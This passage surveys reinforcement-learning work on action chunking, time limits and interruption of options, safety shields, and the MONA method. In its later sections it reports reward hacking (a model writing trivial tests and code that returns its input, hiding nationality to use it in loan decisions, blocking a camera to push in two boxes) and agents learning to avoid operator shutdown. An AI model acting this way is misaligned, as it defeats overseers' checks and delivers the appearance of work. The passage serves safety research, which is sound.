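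A limit well below the chunk's length may reduce performance only slightly, if at all. In the LIBERO tests with chunks of 50, the best fixed execution horizon was never above 15, so a cap of 15 would not have lowered the best result. But for pressing a stapler, executing a fifth of each chunk instead of all of it reduced success by 27 percentage points. A designer would have to measure a cap's effect on each task, and again whenever the policy is retrained.

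## Value learning over action chunks

Many robot policies learn their action chunks by copying people. Chunks can also help agents that learn from reward to estimate how their present actions affect distant rewards.

### Errors in a long chain of updates

Q-learning corrects each value estimate using the estimate for the next time step. If a reward is 1,000 time steps away, its value passes through 1,000 updates before it reaches the first action, and each can add an error. If every update spans 25 time steps, the value passes through only 1,000/25 = 40 updates.

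*Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (Jawaid, 2026) uses a simple model of how these errors accumulate. If each update adds an error of at most ε, the error over a chain of D updates is at most Dε. With ε at 0.001 and a reward of 1, the error can reach 1 after 1,000 updates but only 0.04 after 40. Discounting with γ at 0.999 reduces these figures to about 0.63 and 0.026, but it also reduces the value of the reward to 0.37, so the error in the longer chain could still exceed that value.

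These are worst cases. Errors may partly cancel, but often they don't, because the agent looks for the highest-rated action, which may be one it has never tried and has overrated. The model also assumes that an update spanning 25 time steps adds no more error than one spanning a single step. Jawaid offers the model as intuition, not as a guarantee for agents that use neural networks.

### Why the n-step return is biased

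The traditional way to lengthen an update is the n-step return. It adds up the rewards from n recorded time steps and then uses a value estimate:

Q(s₀, a₀) ← R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ^(n−1) R_n + γ^n max Q(s_n, a′)

This formula credits the first action with everything that happened over the next n time steps, including the results of later actions the agent would not have chosen. The estimate is therefore biased when the data come from another policy.

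For example, suppose the household robot learns from recordings of people steering it. In every recording, it drives forward through the doorway with the cup. The operator then delivers the cup in half of the recordings and drops it in the other half. Ignoring discounting, the n-step return gives "forward" a value of 0.5. The correct value is 1, because the robot can always deliver the cup after driving forward. One-step updates would eventually reach this value, but only by passing it back through the long chain of steps.

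Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, avoid this bias with a method called Q-chunking. Their value function scores a whole chunk of h actions, and the update skips to the end of the chunk:

Q(s₀, a₀ … a_(h−1)) ← R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ^(h−1) R_h + γ^h max Q(s_h, next chunk)

The right-hand side is almost the same as before, but the rewards now come from the exact actions the value function is scoring. The chunk that delivers the cup gets a value of 1 and the chunk that drops it gets 0. The discount γ still applies once per time step, so longer chunks do not extend the horizon as they would under per-decision discounting.

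To act, the agent samples several chunks from a policy trained by imitation, picks the one with the highest value and executes all of it. Li, Zhou and Levine tested chunks of five actions on 25 simulated robot-arm tasks. The agents first trained on recordings and then also on their own experience. By the end, Q-chunking succeeded in 86 per cent of attempts. The same method with single actions reached 63 per cent, and adding n-step returns to that version lowered the figure to 50 per cent.

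Some of this gain may come from better exploration rather than better value estimates. After training on the recordings alone, Q-chunking scored 52 per cent and the single-action version 51. The gap opened only when the robots began to collect their own data. Early in training, the single-action robot paused often, while the robot that executed chunks moved more steadily and reached a wider range of positions.

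Longer chunks shorten the chain of updates, but they helped only up to a point. In tasks with three cubes, a variant of Q-chunking did best with chunks of 10 actions. With chunks of 25, it learned faster at first but performed worse by the end, and with chunks of 50 it never succeeded. Li, Zhou and Levine suspect that the robot reacted too slowly or that its policy could not learn to predict so many actions.

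### Long chunks for learning, short chunks for acting

*Decoupled Q-Chunking* (Li, Park and Levine, December 2025) uses longer action chunks for learning values than for acting. In a typical setting, the agent learns values for chunks of 25 actions but executes only five before it observes and decides again.

Training uses recorded stretches of 25 time steps. One network, the long critic, learns to score all 25 actions. Its target is the discounted reward from the stretch plus the discounted value of the state at the end.

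A second network, the short critic, sees only the first five actions and learns to predict the long critic's score. Its training can penalise an underestimate four times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size. If half of the recorded continuations score 1 and the other half score 0, the short critic then settles at 0.8 instead of the average of 0.5. It thus approximates how good the five actions are when the best continuation follows. (In three of the six test environments, an ordinary average worked best at this stage.)

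A third network estimates the value of each state from the short critic's scores, usually giving more weight to high ones. This estimate supplies the value at the end of the next stretch. When the agent acts, a policy trained by imitation proposes 32 chunks of five actions. The agent executes the chunk the short critic scores highest, observes the new state and repeats.

Li, Park and Levine tested the method in the six hardest environments of OGBench, a benchmark in which agents learn from recordings to reach whatever goal they are given. In these environments, a robot arm arranges cubes or solves puzzles in which pressing a button also switches its neighbours, and a simulated humanoid walks through a maze for more than 3,000 time steps. They used a discount factor of 0.999, which corresponds to a horizon of about 1,000 time steps.

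The table gives success rates in per cent, using the best settings found for each method in each environment. The n-step and one-step agents always execute one action at a time.

| Environment | Actions that Decoupled Q-chunking executes at a time | Decoupled Q-chunking | n-step return | Q-chunking | One-step updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cubes | 5 | 98 | 93 | 20 | 47 |
| Four cubes | 5 | 92 | 27 | 35 | 0 |
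| Eight cubes | 5 | 34 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 1 | 92 | 95 | 48 | 0 |
| Puzzle with 20 buttons | 5 | 96 | 93 | 20 | 19 |
| Puzzle with 24 buttons | 1 | 83 | 91 | 28 | 19 |
| Aggregate | | 82 | 68 | 25 | 14 |

Decoupled Q-chunking had an aggregate score of 82, against 68 for the next best method, the n-step return. Most of its lead came from the tasks with four and eight cubes, while the n-step return did better in the maze and the larger puzzle. When each method had to use the same lengths in all six environments, the averages fell to 73 for Decoupled Q-chunking and 60 for the n-step return.

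The bias of the n-step return seems to matter mainly over long spans. When updates span 25 time steps and the agent executes one action at a time, Decoupled Q-chunking averages 66 and the n-step return 56. When updates span only five steps, Decoupled Q-chunking averages 55 and the n-step return 60. Correcting the bias brought no benefit there, probably because the recorded actions have less time to depart from what the agent would do.

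### When recorded chunks mislead the agent

The chunked update removes the bias of the n-step return but can introduce another. A person steering a robot reacts to what happens, but a robot that later executes the recorded actions as a chunk cannot react until the chunk ends. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking Policies* (Li, 2026), a dissertation that builds on both methods, identifies two conditions that limit this new bias.

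One condition, open-loop consistency, requires that executing the recorded actions from the same starting state, without reacting to new observations, leads to nearly the same states as in the recordings. The probability of any event may differ by at most ε between the two cases.

Suppose a robot has to leave a room that has two closed doors. One, chosen at random, opens 10 time steps into a 25-step chunk. In the recordings, the operator always saw which door opened and drove the robot through it. Both the "left" and "right" chunks therefore succeeded every time, and the long critic assigns both full value. But a robot that executes either chunk without checking which door is open will hit a closed door half the time, so the deviation is 0.5 and the condition fails badly.

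In its weak form, the condition limits the deviation only on average over the recorded chunks, which isn't enough to guarantee a good policy. Suppose an operator always tries a shortcut through the garden first, but the garden door is open on only one errand in 100. The operator drives through when the door is open and otherwise turns back. Executing all the recorded chunks blind would change the outcome in only about 1 per cent of cases. But the chunk that drives straight through succeeded every time it was recorded and has the shortest route, so the agent always chooses it and hits the closed door on 99 errands out of 100. Li, Park and Levine prove that such lucky successes can make an agent lose almost half of the highest possible value.

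The strong form limits the deviation for each recorded chunk separately, which rules out the garden example. If the recordings also include the chunks an optimal policy would use, and those chunks meet the condition, the loss has an upper limit that does not depend on the quality of the rest of the data. But this limit is loose. With γ at 0.999 and chunks of 25, the limit exceeds the highest possible value once ε is above about 0.017.

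The second condition, bounded optimality variability, concerns an agent that executes only the first action of its chosen chunk and then decides again. It compares outcomes, where an outcome is the reward collected over the next h time steps plus the discounted value of the final state under the best possible policy. Within each source of data, outcomes that follow the same state and first action may differ by at most ϑ_L. Across all the data, outcomes that follow the same state and whole chunk may differ by at most ϑ_G. If one of the sources is an optimal policy, the agent's loss is at most

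ϑ_L/(1−γ) + 2ϑ_G/((1−γ)(1−γ^h))

The two-door example meets this condition, because the operator always got through and every outcome was equally good. A robot that executes single actions decides again at every time step, so it starts forward, sees which door has opened and drives through it every time. With the same data and values, a robot that executes whole chunks fails half the time.

The garden example violates the condition because, after the same first action towards the garden, some recordings end with a quick delivery and others with a long detour. A robot that keeps observing will not crash into the closed door, but it will keep walking to the garden and back because the critic overrates that route.

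With γ at 0.999 and chunks of 25, the formula multiplies ϑ_L by 1,000 and ϑ_G by about 81,000, so it guarantees little unless the data are extremely regular. The theory is more useful for explaining why an agent can benefit from learning over long chunks while executing short ones.

### Adding subgoals

Jawaid's method, Hierarchical Implicit Q-Chunking, shortens the chain of updates in another way. A high-level policy picks a subgoal c time steps ahead, and a low-level policy reaches it by executing chunks that each last k time steps. A task of T time steps then needs T/c updates at the high level and c/k at the low level. For T = 1,000 and k = 5, the total is smallest when subgoals are about 71 time steps apart, at about 28 updates, compared with 200 for chunks of the same length without subgoals.

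On nine OGBench tasks, the method succeeded in 53 per cent of trials on average, compared with 42 per cent for a similar hierarchy without chunks and 26 per cent for Decoupled Q-chunking. The largest gains were in mazes. In the giant humanoid maze, success rose from 10 per cent with the hierarchy without chunks to 33 per cent. Decoupled Q-chunking did better on the 24-button puzzle (16 per cent to 1) and on a task with several household objects (76 per cent to 65).

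Decoupled Q-chunking solved none of the humanoid trials in Jawaid's experiments, although it solved 92 per cent in those by Li, Park and Levine. Jawaid used smaller networks, a quarter as many examples per training step, and no simplified description of the goal. The comparison therefore shows how the methods perform under one modest budget and doesn't settle which is better.

Jawaid's agent used a discount factor of 0.99, which corresponds to a horizon of about 100 time steps. It still reached goals thousands of time steps away in a third of the humanoid trials, so even the discount factor can be a poor guide to how far ahead an agent's behaviour is directed.

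### Using values to choose the duration

The methods described so far use chunks of fixed length. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) described an agent that also uses its value function to choose how much of a chunk to execute. The agent scores the first action, the first two, and so on, then randomly picks how many to execute, with higher-scoring options more likely.

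*ACSAC* (2026) tests a similar idea on the three-cube tasks, with durations between one and five actions. The agent succeeded in 98 per cent of trials when it chose the duration in each state, but in 32 to 69 per cent when the experimenters fixed the duration. All versions used the same networks, which had been trained with the adaptive rule, so the test may understate how well an agent trained with a fixed duration could perform.

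As with adaptive execution in robots, the length of the predicted chunk limits how long the agent can act before observing again. Within that limit, the duration depends on values that include distant rewards. The agent might stop after one action because observing again would help it reach a goal hundreds of time steps away.

### How often an agent decides does not reveal its optimisation horizon

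None of these papers aims to limit how far ahead agents plan, so the implications for control are inferences from their results. In the humanoid maze, the one-step agent, the n-step agent and Decoupled Q-chunking all decide again at every time step, so an inspection that recorded only how long they act between decisions could not distinguish them. But the one-step agent never reached the goal, while the other two reached it in more than 90 per cent of trials. An agent trained with γ at 0 could also have an execution horizon of one time step.

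Shortening the execution horizon can make an agent better at pursuing a distant goal. Li, Park and Levine took a Q-chunking agent trained on chunks of five actions and had it execute only the first action of each. Its success rate rose from 48 to 80 per cent in the humanoid maze and changed by at most five percentage points in the other environments.

An inspector can't determine the optimisation horizon from the length of the critic's chunk either. A critic that scores 25 actions also counts later rewards, because its target includes the value of the state where the chunk ends. If the designers removed that value from the update, the critic would count rewards from only 25 time steps. The agent might still pursue longer plans that it had learned by imitation. To find the horizon, the inspector would need to know the discount factor and the update rule used in training.

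## Time limits, interruption and shields on options

Designers who can't rely on what an agent has learned can impose limits from outside. They can cap how long each option runs, give an operator a stop button, or add a filter that checks an option before it starts.

### A clock on every option

The simplest rule ends an option after D time steps, regardless of its termination function. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced the options framework and allowed for such a "timeout". A termination function that depends only on the current state can't track elapsed time, so the paper also defines semi-Markov options, whose policy and termination function may depend on everything that has happened since the option began. Adding a clock to the state also makes a timeout possible.

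A clock prevents an option-critic agent from running a single option for a whole episode. It also provides the maximum option duration that a limit on search depth requires. But the high-level policy can still choose the same option again. Suppose the household robot needs 80 time steps to reach the shelf and its designers set D to 10. "Go to the shelf" ends after 10 time steps, but it still has the highest value of any option, so the robot picks it eight times in a row and takes the same path as before.

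Under Sutton and colleagues' definitions, running option a until it ends and then option b counts as a new option, ab. An agent limited to 10-step options can therefore still carry out a 100-step course of action by running ten of them in sequence. A law that capped the length of each autonomous action would leave the same gap.

Restarting an option doesn't change the agent's path if the option's policy depends only on the current state. An option that uses its own history loses it at every restart. For example, an option for searching a cupboard might remember which shelves it has checked. If the clock restarts it every 10 time steps, it may keep returning to the top shelf. A time limit therefore disrupts plans that depend on this history, but not plans that the agent can resume from what it sees.

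The time limit shortens the optimisation horizon only when discounting is applied per decision. With a discount of 0.95 per decision, the delivered cup has a weight of 0.86 if the errand takes three decisions and 0.36 if it takes 20.

The time limit gives a person or a monitoring program regular chances to step in. The agent has to choose again at least once every D time steps, and at each choice the person or program can inspect the state, remove options from the list or order a stop. For the household robot with D at 10, this happens at least once a second. That is too fast for a person to approve each choice, so a longer limit or an automatic monitor would be more realistic.

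A time limit on each option would not be enough to stop an agent from continuing a plan in the next option. Banning the same option twice in a row would fail if two options had similar policies, because the agent could alternate between them. Designers could erase the agent's memory between options and leave the value of the final state out of training, so that each option gets credit only for rewards that arrive before it ends. Even then, the agent could resume a plan from traces in the environment, such as an open cupboard door, and habits from earlier training might persist. An overseer would still have to judge whether the next option continues something unwanted.

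### When the agent drops its own option

An agent can also interrupt an option at any time step where switching to another option has a higher value than continuing.

Sutton and colleagues prove that interrupting options this way never lowers the expected return compared with running every option to its end. Each switch replaces a lower value with a higher one, and later switches can only add to the gain. The proof assumes correct values, so an agent with poor estimates may drop a good option for a worse one. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021) extends interruption to agents that maximise average reward instead of discounted return.

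Interruption makes agents more flexible but gives people no extra control, because the agent switches options based on its own value estimates. A robot running the option "wait for approval" would abandon it as soon as "go to the shelf" had a higher value. Designers who want an option to work as a commitment have to exempt it from interruption. The agent still maximises the same discounted return, so its optimisation horizon doesn't change.

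### When an operator interrupts

An operator's interruption raises a different problem, because the agent may learn to avoid it. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, the operator shuts it down and brings it in, so it gets no reward. The average reward for going outside falls to 0.5, less than for sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside. By protecting the robot from the rain, the operator has unintentionally changed its task.

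Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. Much like an option, an interruption has three parts: a function that sets where it may start, a policy that takes over (for example, "stop all motion"), and a number θ that caps the probability of the takeover. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

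Q-learning has this property because it updates the value of an action using the best action available in the next state, even if the operator forces the agent to take a different one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that an interrupted Q-learning agent still converges to the policy that would be best without interruptions.

Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, does not have this property. It updates using the action the agent actually takes next, even a forced one, so it learns the value of being interrupted. In Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample, γ is 0.5 and the agent can get a reward of 0.9 per time step in one place, where nobody interrupts it, or 1 per time step in another. Without interruptions, the two choices are worth 1.8 and 2. If the operator interrupts the agent in the second place at least half the time, that choice is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that accounts for interruptions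 avoids it. A small change repairs Sarsa by using an action drawn from the agent's own policy, instead of the forced one, in the update after an interruption.

The proofs for both algorithms assume a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other, so they exclude a robot that breaks itself beyond repair. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state. This is why θ, the highest probability that the agent obeys the button once someone has pressed it, has to start below 1. One schedule that satisfies the proof sets θ to 1 − 1/log t after t time steps. A robot that acts ten times a second would reach a million time steps after about 28 hours, and it would still ignore a pressed button on about 7 per cent of time steps. It chooses at random again at each step, so if the operator kept pressing, it would ignore the button twice in a row only about 0.5 per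 cent of the time. Whether θ can rise faster without losing the guarantee is an open question.

Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have specified the right reward. Their method stops interruptions from distorting what the agent learns, but it doesn't correct a bad goal or shorten the agent's horizon. It covers only interruptions that act on the agent's policy. If a person instead blocks a doorway, the obstacle is part of the environment, and a Q-learning agent can learn to go around it.

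Orseau and Armstrong leave open two questions that matter for options. The first is whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. Many current agents, including option-critic, learn at least partly in this way. The second is how to handle scheduled interruptions, which the agent knows about in advance and should prepare for. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that these may need a completely different solution. A clock that ends every option after D time steps is an interruption of this kind.

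Their proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also concern single actions. With options, the result probably depends on how the agent records an interrupted option. Suppose an operator stops the robot as it carries the cup and sends it back to the kitchen. If the robot records that "carry it to the table" ended where the operator stopped it, its update can include the value of resuming from there. If it records that the option ended in the kitchen, the update attributes the effects of the operator's detour to the option, and the robot may learn to avoid that option. This is an inference from the update rules, and nobody appears to have tested it.

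### A shield that scores options before they start

A stop button depends on someone noticing the danger. A shield is a program that makes unsafe choices less likely or rules them out. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) built a shield for options. Their shield extends an earlier one that scored only the next action, using rules such as "moving into a cell with a pedestrian is unsafe".

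The new shield estimates the probability that a whole option will run safely. It multiplies the safety probabilities of the actions in each possible run, then averages these products over all possible runs, which can differ in length. If each action is safe with probability 0.99, a run of 10 time steps is safe with probability 0.90, a run of 50 with 0.61 and a run of 90 with 0.40.

Because the shield averages over runs, an option's score depends on the distribution of its durations, not only on their mean. An option that lasts 10 or 90 time steps with equal probability has the same mean duration as one that always lasts 50. Its score is 0.65, slightly higher than the other's 0.61, even though half of its runs are much more dangerous.

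Listing every possible run would take too long, so the shield calculates the score recursively:

P(safe | s, o) = E[P(safe | s, a) · (β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P(safe | s′, o))]

The option takes action a in state s and reaches s′. With probability β(s′) it ends there, and the shield counts no further risk. Otherwise, the shield multiplies by the safety of the rest of the option. The correct risk estimate therefore depends on the termination function β.

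Before each decision, the shield multiplies the high-level policy's probability for each option by that option's safety score, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the policy picks a risky option with probability 0.9 and a safer one with probability 0.1, and their scores are 0.3 and 0.9. The products are 0.27 and 0.09, so the agent still picks the risky option three times out of four. If both options had a score of 0.01, the probabilities wouldn't change. The shield rules out an option only if its score is zero and another option has a higher one.

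### What the shield guarantees

Ascari and colleagues prove that if every option ends within N time steps, the recursive equation has exactly one solution, and repeated calculation reaches it in at most N rounds from any starting guess. After k rounds, the results from two starting guesses can differ only to the extent that the option might last longer than k steps. A hard time limit ensures that every option ends in time, but the score then also depends on how much time the option has left, so the state must include that time.

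The theorem shows that the safety score is well defined, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will be safe. The score is correct only if the rules and sensors are correct, and its calculation assumes that, for a given run, the safety of each action is independent of the safety of the others. The exact calculation also requires a model of how the environment responds to actions. The shield avoids needing this model by training a network, the safety critic, on observed transitions, but the theorem doesn't limit the network's errors.

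The score also ignores everything that happens after the option ends. An option that stops just before a dangerous crossing gets a high score, even if every way out of the crossing is unsafe. A shorter time limit gives people more chances to intervene, but it also means that each score covers fewer steps. If each action is safe with probability 0.99, a 100-step option has a score of 0.37. A limit of 10 steps would divide it into ten options with scores of about 0.90 each, although the full 100 steps would be just as risky.

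### Testing the shield in a simulated city

Ascari and colleagues tested the shield in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a fixed goal. Half of the episodes took place during school time, when pedestrians blocked the shortest route. Four ready-made options each took the agent to the next intersection in one direction.

The larger map had 43 × 43 cells and a military zone that was always off limits, so the safe route required a long detour. The smaller map had 23 × 23 cells and simulated inertia by forcing the agent to repeat its last action with probability 0.3. An agent that waited until it was next to a pedestrian before turning might therefore fail to turn.

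All the agents learned with PPO, a widely used policy-search algorithm, for 500,000 time steps, with ten random seeds per method. One version of the shield used a safety critic trained in advance, and the other used a critic trained alongside the policy. The comparison agents included ones with the earlier one-step shield, fixed penalties for violations, and a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty during training to keep violations below a target. The table shows how much the new shield reduced safety violations.

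| Map | Compared with | Critic trained in advance | Critic trained alongside the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Options without a safety method | Almost no violations | 87% fewer |
| Large | Options with the Lagrangian method | Almost no violations | 83% fewer |
| Small, with inertia | Options with the Lagrangian method | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Small, with inertia | Options with fixed penalties | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |
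| Small, with inertia | Single actions with the one-step shield | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |

On the large map, only the two comparison agents in the table consistently reached the goal. The one-step shield also kept violations low there, but its agent never learned the task. On the small map, every method reached the goal almost as quickly as possible, so the shield gained its advantage there without hurting task performance.

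These percentages don't show how many violations remained. In preliminary runs with the chosen settings, the Lagrangian agent had about 773 violations on the large map and 77 on the small one. If the main runs were similar, the agent that trained its critic alongside its policy still had roughly 130 and 15. Training the critic in advance avoids most of these, but it requires collecting data first. Outside a simulator, that could mean letting a robot try dangerous options before the shield can recognise them.

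The test also favoured the shield because the rules were correct, the sensors had no noise, and every option had a fixed policy and ended at an intersection. Ascari and colleagues leave the safe learning of options to future work.

### Safety checks inside driving options

In *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, De Cooman and Suykens (2025) build safety conditions into the options themselves. Their simulated car drives on a three-lane highway and has options for changing lanes, changing speed, keeping its course and emergency braking. A lane change takes about five seconds. The car can start one only if it looks safe, and it checks again at every time step and ends the option if the lane change no longer looks safe.

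The check compares braking distances. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second behind another at 25, and both can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The car behind needs 90 metres to stop and the one in front needs 62.5. With a minimum safe gap of 5 metres, a starting gap of 40 metres passes because 12.5 metres would remain after both had stopped, while a starting gap of 30 metres fails because only 2.5 metres would remain. To check a lane change, the software models the car as already in its new position, with the surrounding traffic unchanged, and applies the test to the states in between.

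Emergency braking is always available and lasts one time step, after which the car chooses again. Lane changes also end if the car's speed falls below 3 metres per second, since a very slow car might otherwise never complete one. De Cooman and Suykens mention interruptible options as an alternative but do not test them.

None of the trained cars crashed during training or evaluation, including one that had no options but used the same braking test to limit its actions, so the result supports the test more than it supports options. The other cars in the simulator followed fixed rules, which made them more predictable than real drivers. The hybrid version performed best. It adjusted its speed at every time step and used options only for changing lanes.

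Robots can use a similar check to respond to people. In *DynoPlan* by Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy (2019), a two-armed robot assembling gears has one option for moving an arm quickly and another for moving it cautiously. The probability that the fast option ends depends on how close a person is. In the trials, the robot had to change options when a person entered the scene.

### When learned durations weaken a guarantee

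The driving software repeats its check at every time step, so it does not need to predict how long an option will last. If training made lane changes longer, the check would still apply throughout. Ascari and colleagues' shield instead makes its estimate before the option starts, so the estimate depends on how long the option will run.

The shield's correct scores don't depend on how the high-level policy chooses among the options, so that policy can keep learning without making them out of date. But if the agent also learns its termination functions, as in option-critic, the correct scores change during training. Suppose an option lasts 10 time steps and each action is safe with probability 0.99, so the safety critic learns a score of 0.90. If training then lengthens the option to 100 time steps, the true probability of staying safe falls to 0.37, but a critic that has stopped learning still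 gives 0.90. A critic that keeps learning will eventually adjust, but its scores may be too high in the meantime.

If options instead shrink to a single time step, the shield looks only one step ahead, even if every score is accurate. It then does the same job as the one-step shield, which allowed far more violations on the map with inertia.

Ascari and colleagues write that their method could easily be combined with any method that learns options. The software may allow this, but their theorem assumes fixed options, so it doesn't cover a period in which the options keep changing.

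A hard time limit could make the shield more robust. Designers could calculate each score as if the option always ran for the full D time steps. Ending earlier can only remove risks from the product, so the score would be a lower bound on the option's safety for any termination function. This follows from the shield's formula, but nobody has tested it. The bound may be very cautious, because an option that normally stops at an intersection would be scored as if it drove on. The bound would hold only while the option's policy stayed the same, so designers would have to freeze that policy or recalculate the score after every update.

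## MONA: training on one step at a time with an overseer's approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shortens an agent's optimisation horizon, whereas time limits and shields usually restrict only its options. The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, comes from Google DeepMind and credits each action only with its immediate reward. Part of that reward comes from an overseer, a person or another AI system, who judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the task, so the agent can learn to work towards distant goals, but mainly in ways that make sense to the overseer.

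MONA targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers don't want. A chatbot that flatters users to get good ratings does this in a single step. Other hacks need preparation, so a coding agent might first write tests that are far too easy and then write bad code that passes them. Farquhar and colleagues call a hack multi-step if at least two of its steps were necessary for the high return and neither was enough alone.

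Developers usually deal with a hack by noticing it and changing the reward. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for agents whose hacks people can no longer recognise. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah assume that people can judge a single action more easily than a long series of actions, and that single-step hacks are usually less dangerous.

### The ordinary objective and the MONA objective

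In state s_i, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a_i that maximises

r(s_i, a_i) + E[γ r(s_(i+1), a_(i+1)) + γ² r(s_(i+2), a_(i+2)) + … + γ^(T−i) r(s_T, a_T)]

where T is the last step of the episode. MONA looks for the action that maximises

rI(s_i, a_i) + rA(s_i, a_i)

Here rI is the instantaneous reward from the environment, and rA is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Leaving out all later rewards has the same effect as setting γ to 0.

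Suppose the household robot stands in the doorway with the cup, 90 time steps from the table. "Forward" and "back" both earn an instantaneous reward of 0, so the two commands would tie without the overseer's approval. If the overseer gives "forward" an approval of 0.4 and "back" 0.1, the robot learns to go forward. The calculation for this action doesn't include whether the cup eventually reaches the table.

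David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA, told the podcaster Daniel Filan that training chatbots on human ratings is in a sense MONA already, because developers typically optimise one response at a time. Process supervision is similar in that it rewards individual reasoning steps, but developers who use it today typically maximise the sum of those rewards, so, unlike in MONA, an early step gets credit for later rewards it helps produce.

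A MONA agent's performance depends on the approval it receives. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of the next state under the best possible policy, the agent learns a best possible policy. If the approval equals that state's value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. In principle it can do better, because at every step it picks the action after which the expert would earn the most, and the expert might have picked a worse one.

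Both proofs measure success by the reward the designers specified. If that reward has a loophole, the best policy exploits it, and approval based on that policy would teach the agent to exploit it too. The safety benefit therefore depends on an overseer who does not value actions for helping to exploit a loophole.

### Which later events the agent has reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues analyse the agent's incentives with a diagram in which arrows run from each action, state or reward to whatever it influences. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could get more reward by controlling that thing. By an earlier theorem, such an incentive is possible exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the action, through that thing, to a reward that is counted in training.

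In ordinary reinforcement learning, such chains run from the present action through every later state to every later reward. In MONA, training counts only the present instantaneous reward and the present approval, so the chains stop there. Theorem 3.1 states the result. When a MONA agent takes action a_i, it has a control incentive over s_i, rI_i and rA_i, but not over any of the later states s_(i+1) to s_T or the later rewards. An ordinary agent has a control incentive over all the states from s_i to s_T and all the rewards from r_i to r_T. (In this theorem, s_i stands for the state that the action affects.)

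So a MONA agent still has reason to make its present action look better to the overseer than it is, but no reason to take steps now that would help it mislead the overseer later. The theorem holds only if the approval doesn't depend on what happens later. If the overseer waits to see how things turn out, a new arrow runs from the later states to the approval, and the incentive to control those states returns.

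### Writing the tests, then the code

In the test-driven development experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, had to solve simple programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote ten tests for the problem, and a separate copy of the model, which did not learn, rated them for validity and correctness. The model then wrote the code and earned a score equal to the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. The rater's instructions did not reward tests for covering the whole problem. The experimenters trained the model on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation.

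Both methods used the same rewards, and differed only in that ordinary training also counted the score for the code when adjusting the choice of tests. The rating for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the score for the code. Suppose thorough tests get a rating of 0.9 and the code passes 70 per cent of them, while trivial tests get 0.8 and the code passes them all. Under ordinary training, thorough tests earn 0.09 + 0.70 = 0.79 and trivial tests earn 0.08 + 1.00 = 1.08, so training favours trivial tests. MONA favours thorough tests because it counts only the weighted ratings, 0.09 and 0.08.

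In ten runs with each method, the ordinary agent learned the hack. After about 500 training steps, when asked for a function to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and submitted a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent submitted a function that sorted the list. Ordinary training produced higher measured rewards, but MONA produced better code, according to high-quality tests held out of training. Agents under both methods tried the hack during training, so the MONA agent did not avoid it merely by never finding it.

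Gemini was already good at problems like these, so the experimenters told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution, to leave room for improvement during training. They suspect that this artificial instruction affected how the model explored and learned.

Filan pointed out that a trivial test can be correct, and that if it earned the same rating as a thorough one, MONA would not favour the thorough one. Lindner agreed that training would then not push the model away from trivial tests, although he expected the model not to start with them. He thought the rater probably also had a slight preference for more comprehensive tests, despite its instructions, but the team never tested a reward for correctness alone. The result therefore suggests that the overseer did not need to recognise the hack, but probably did need to rate the preparation for it slightly below honest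 work. This is a narrower claim than that MONA stops hacks the overseer cannot see. Ordinary training with the same rater still produced the hack.

In another two-step task, ordinary training taught the model to hide an applicant's nationality in its own summary of a loan application and then use it to decide on the loan. With MONA, the decisions did not depend on nationality. A test with two agents bidding against each other was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, but the agents never settled on this strategy, so the test could not show whether MONA would prevent it.

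### A camera, two boxes and up to 50 moves

Two steps are too few to study longer horizons, so Farquhar and colleagues also used a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, usually of 4 × 4 squares. The agent can push two boxes. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move, with at most 50 moves. The designers want it to push in only one box. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. But if the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push in both. An intended solution in 8 moves earns 0.92, while a hack in 25 moves earns 1.75.

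The experimenters calculated the agent's values exactly by working backwards from a horizon that they could set from 1 to 50 moves. For the approval, they used the value function of a policy that pushes in only one box. With a horizon of one move, the agent behaved as intended. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera, at first only from starting positions where the hack took few moves.

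They then added random noise to the approval to imitate a less reliable overseer. With a lot of noise, an agent with a very short horizon often failed at the task and needed a longer one to compensate. The range of horizons that produced the intended behaviour shrank, but Lindner told Filan that something like 5 to 15 moves still worked, and that the noise did much less damage than he had expected. He also called random noise a fairly benign kind of error. An overseer who consistently favoured the preparations for a hack would be a bigger threat, and the experiment did not include one.

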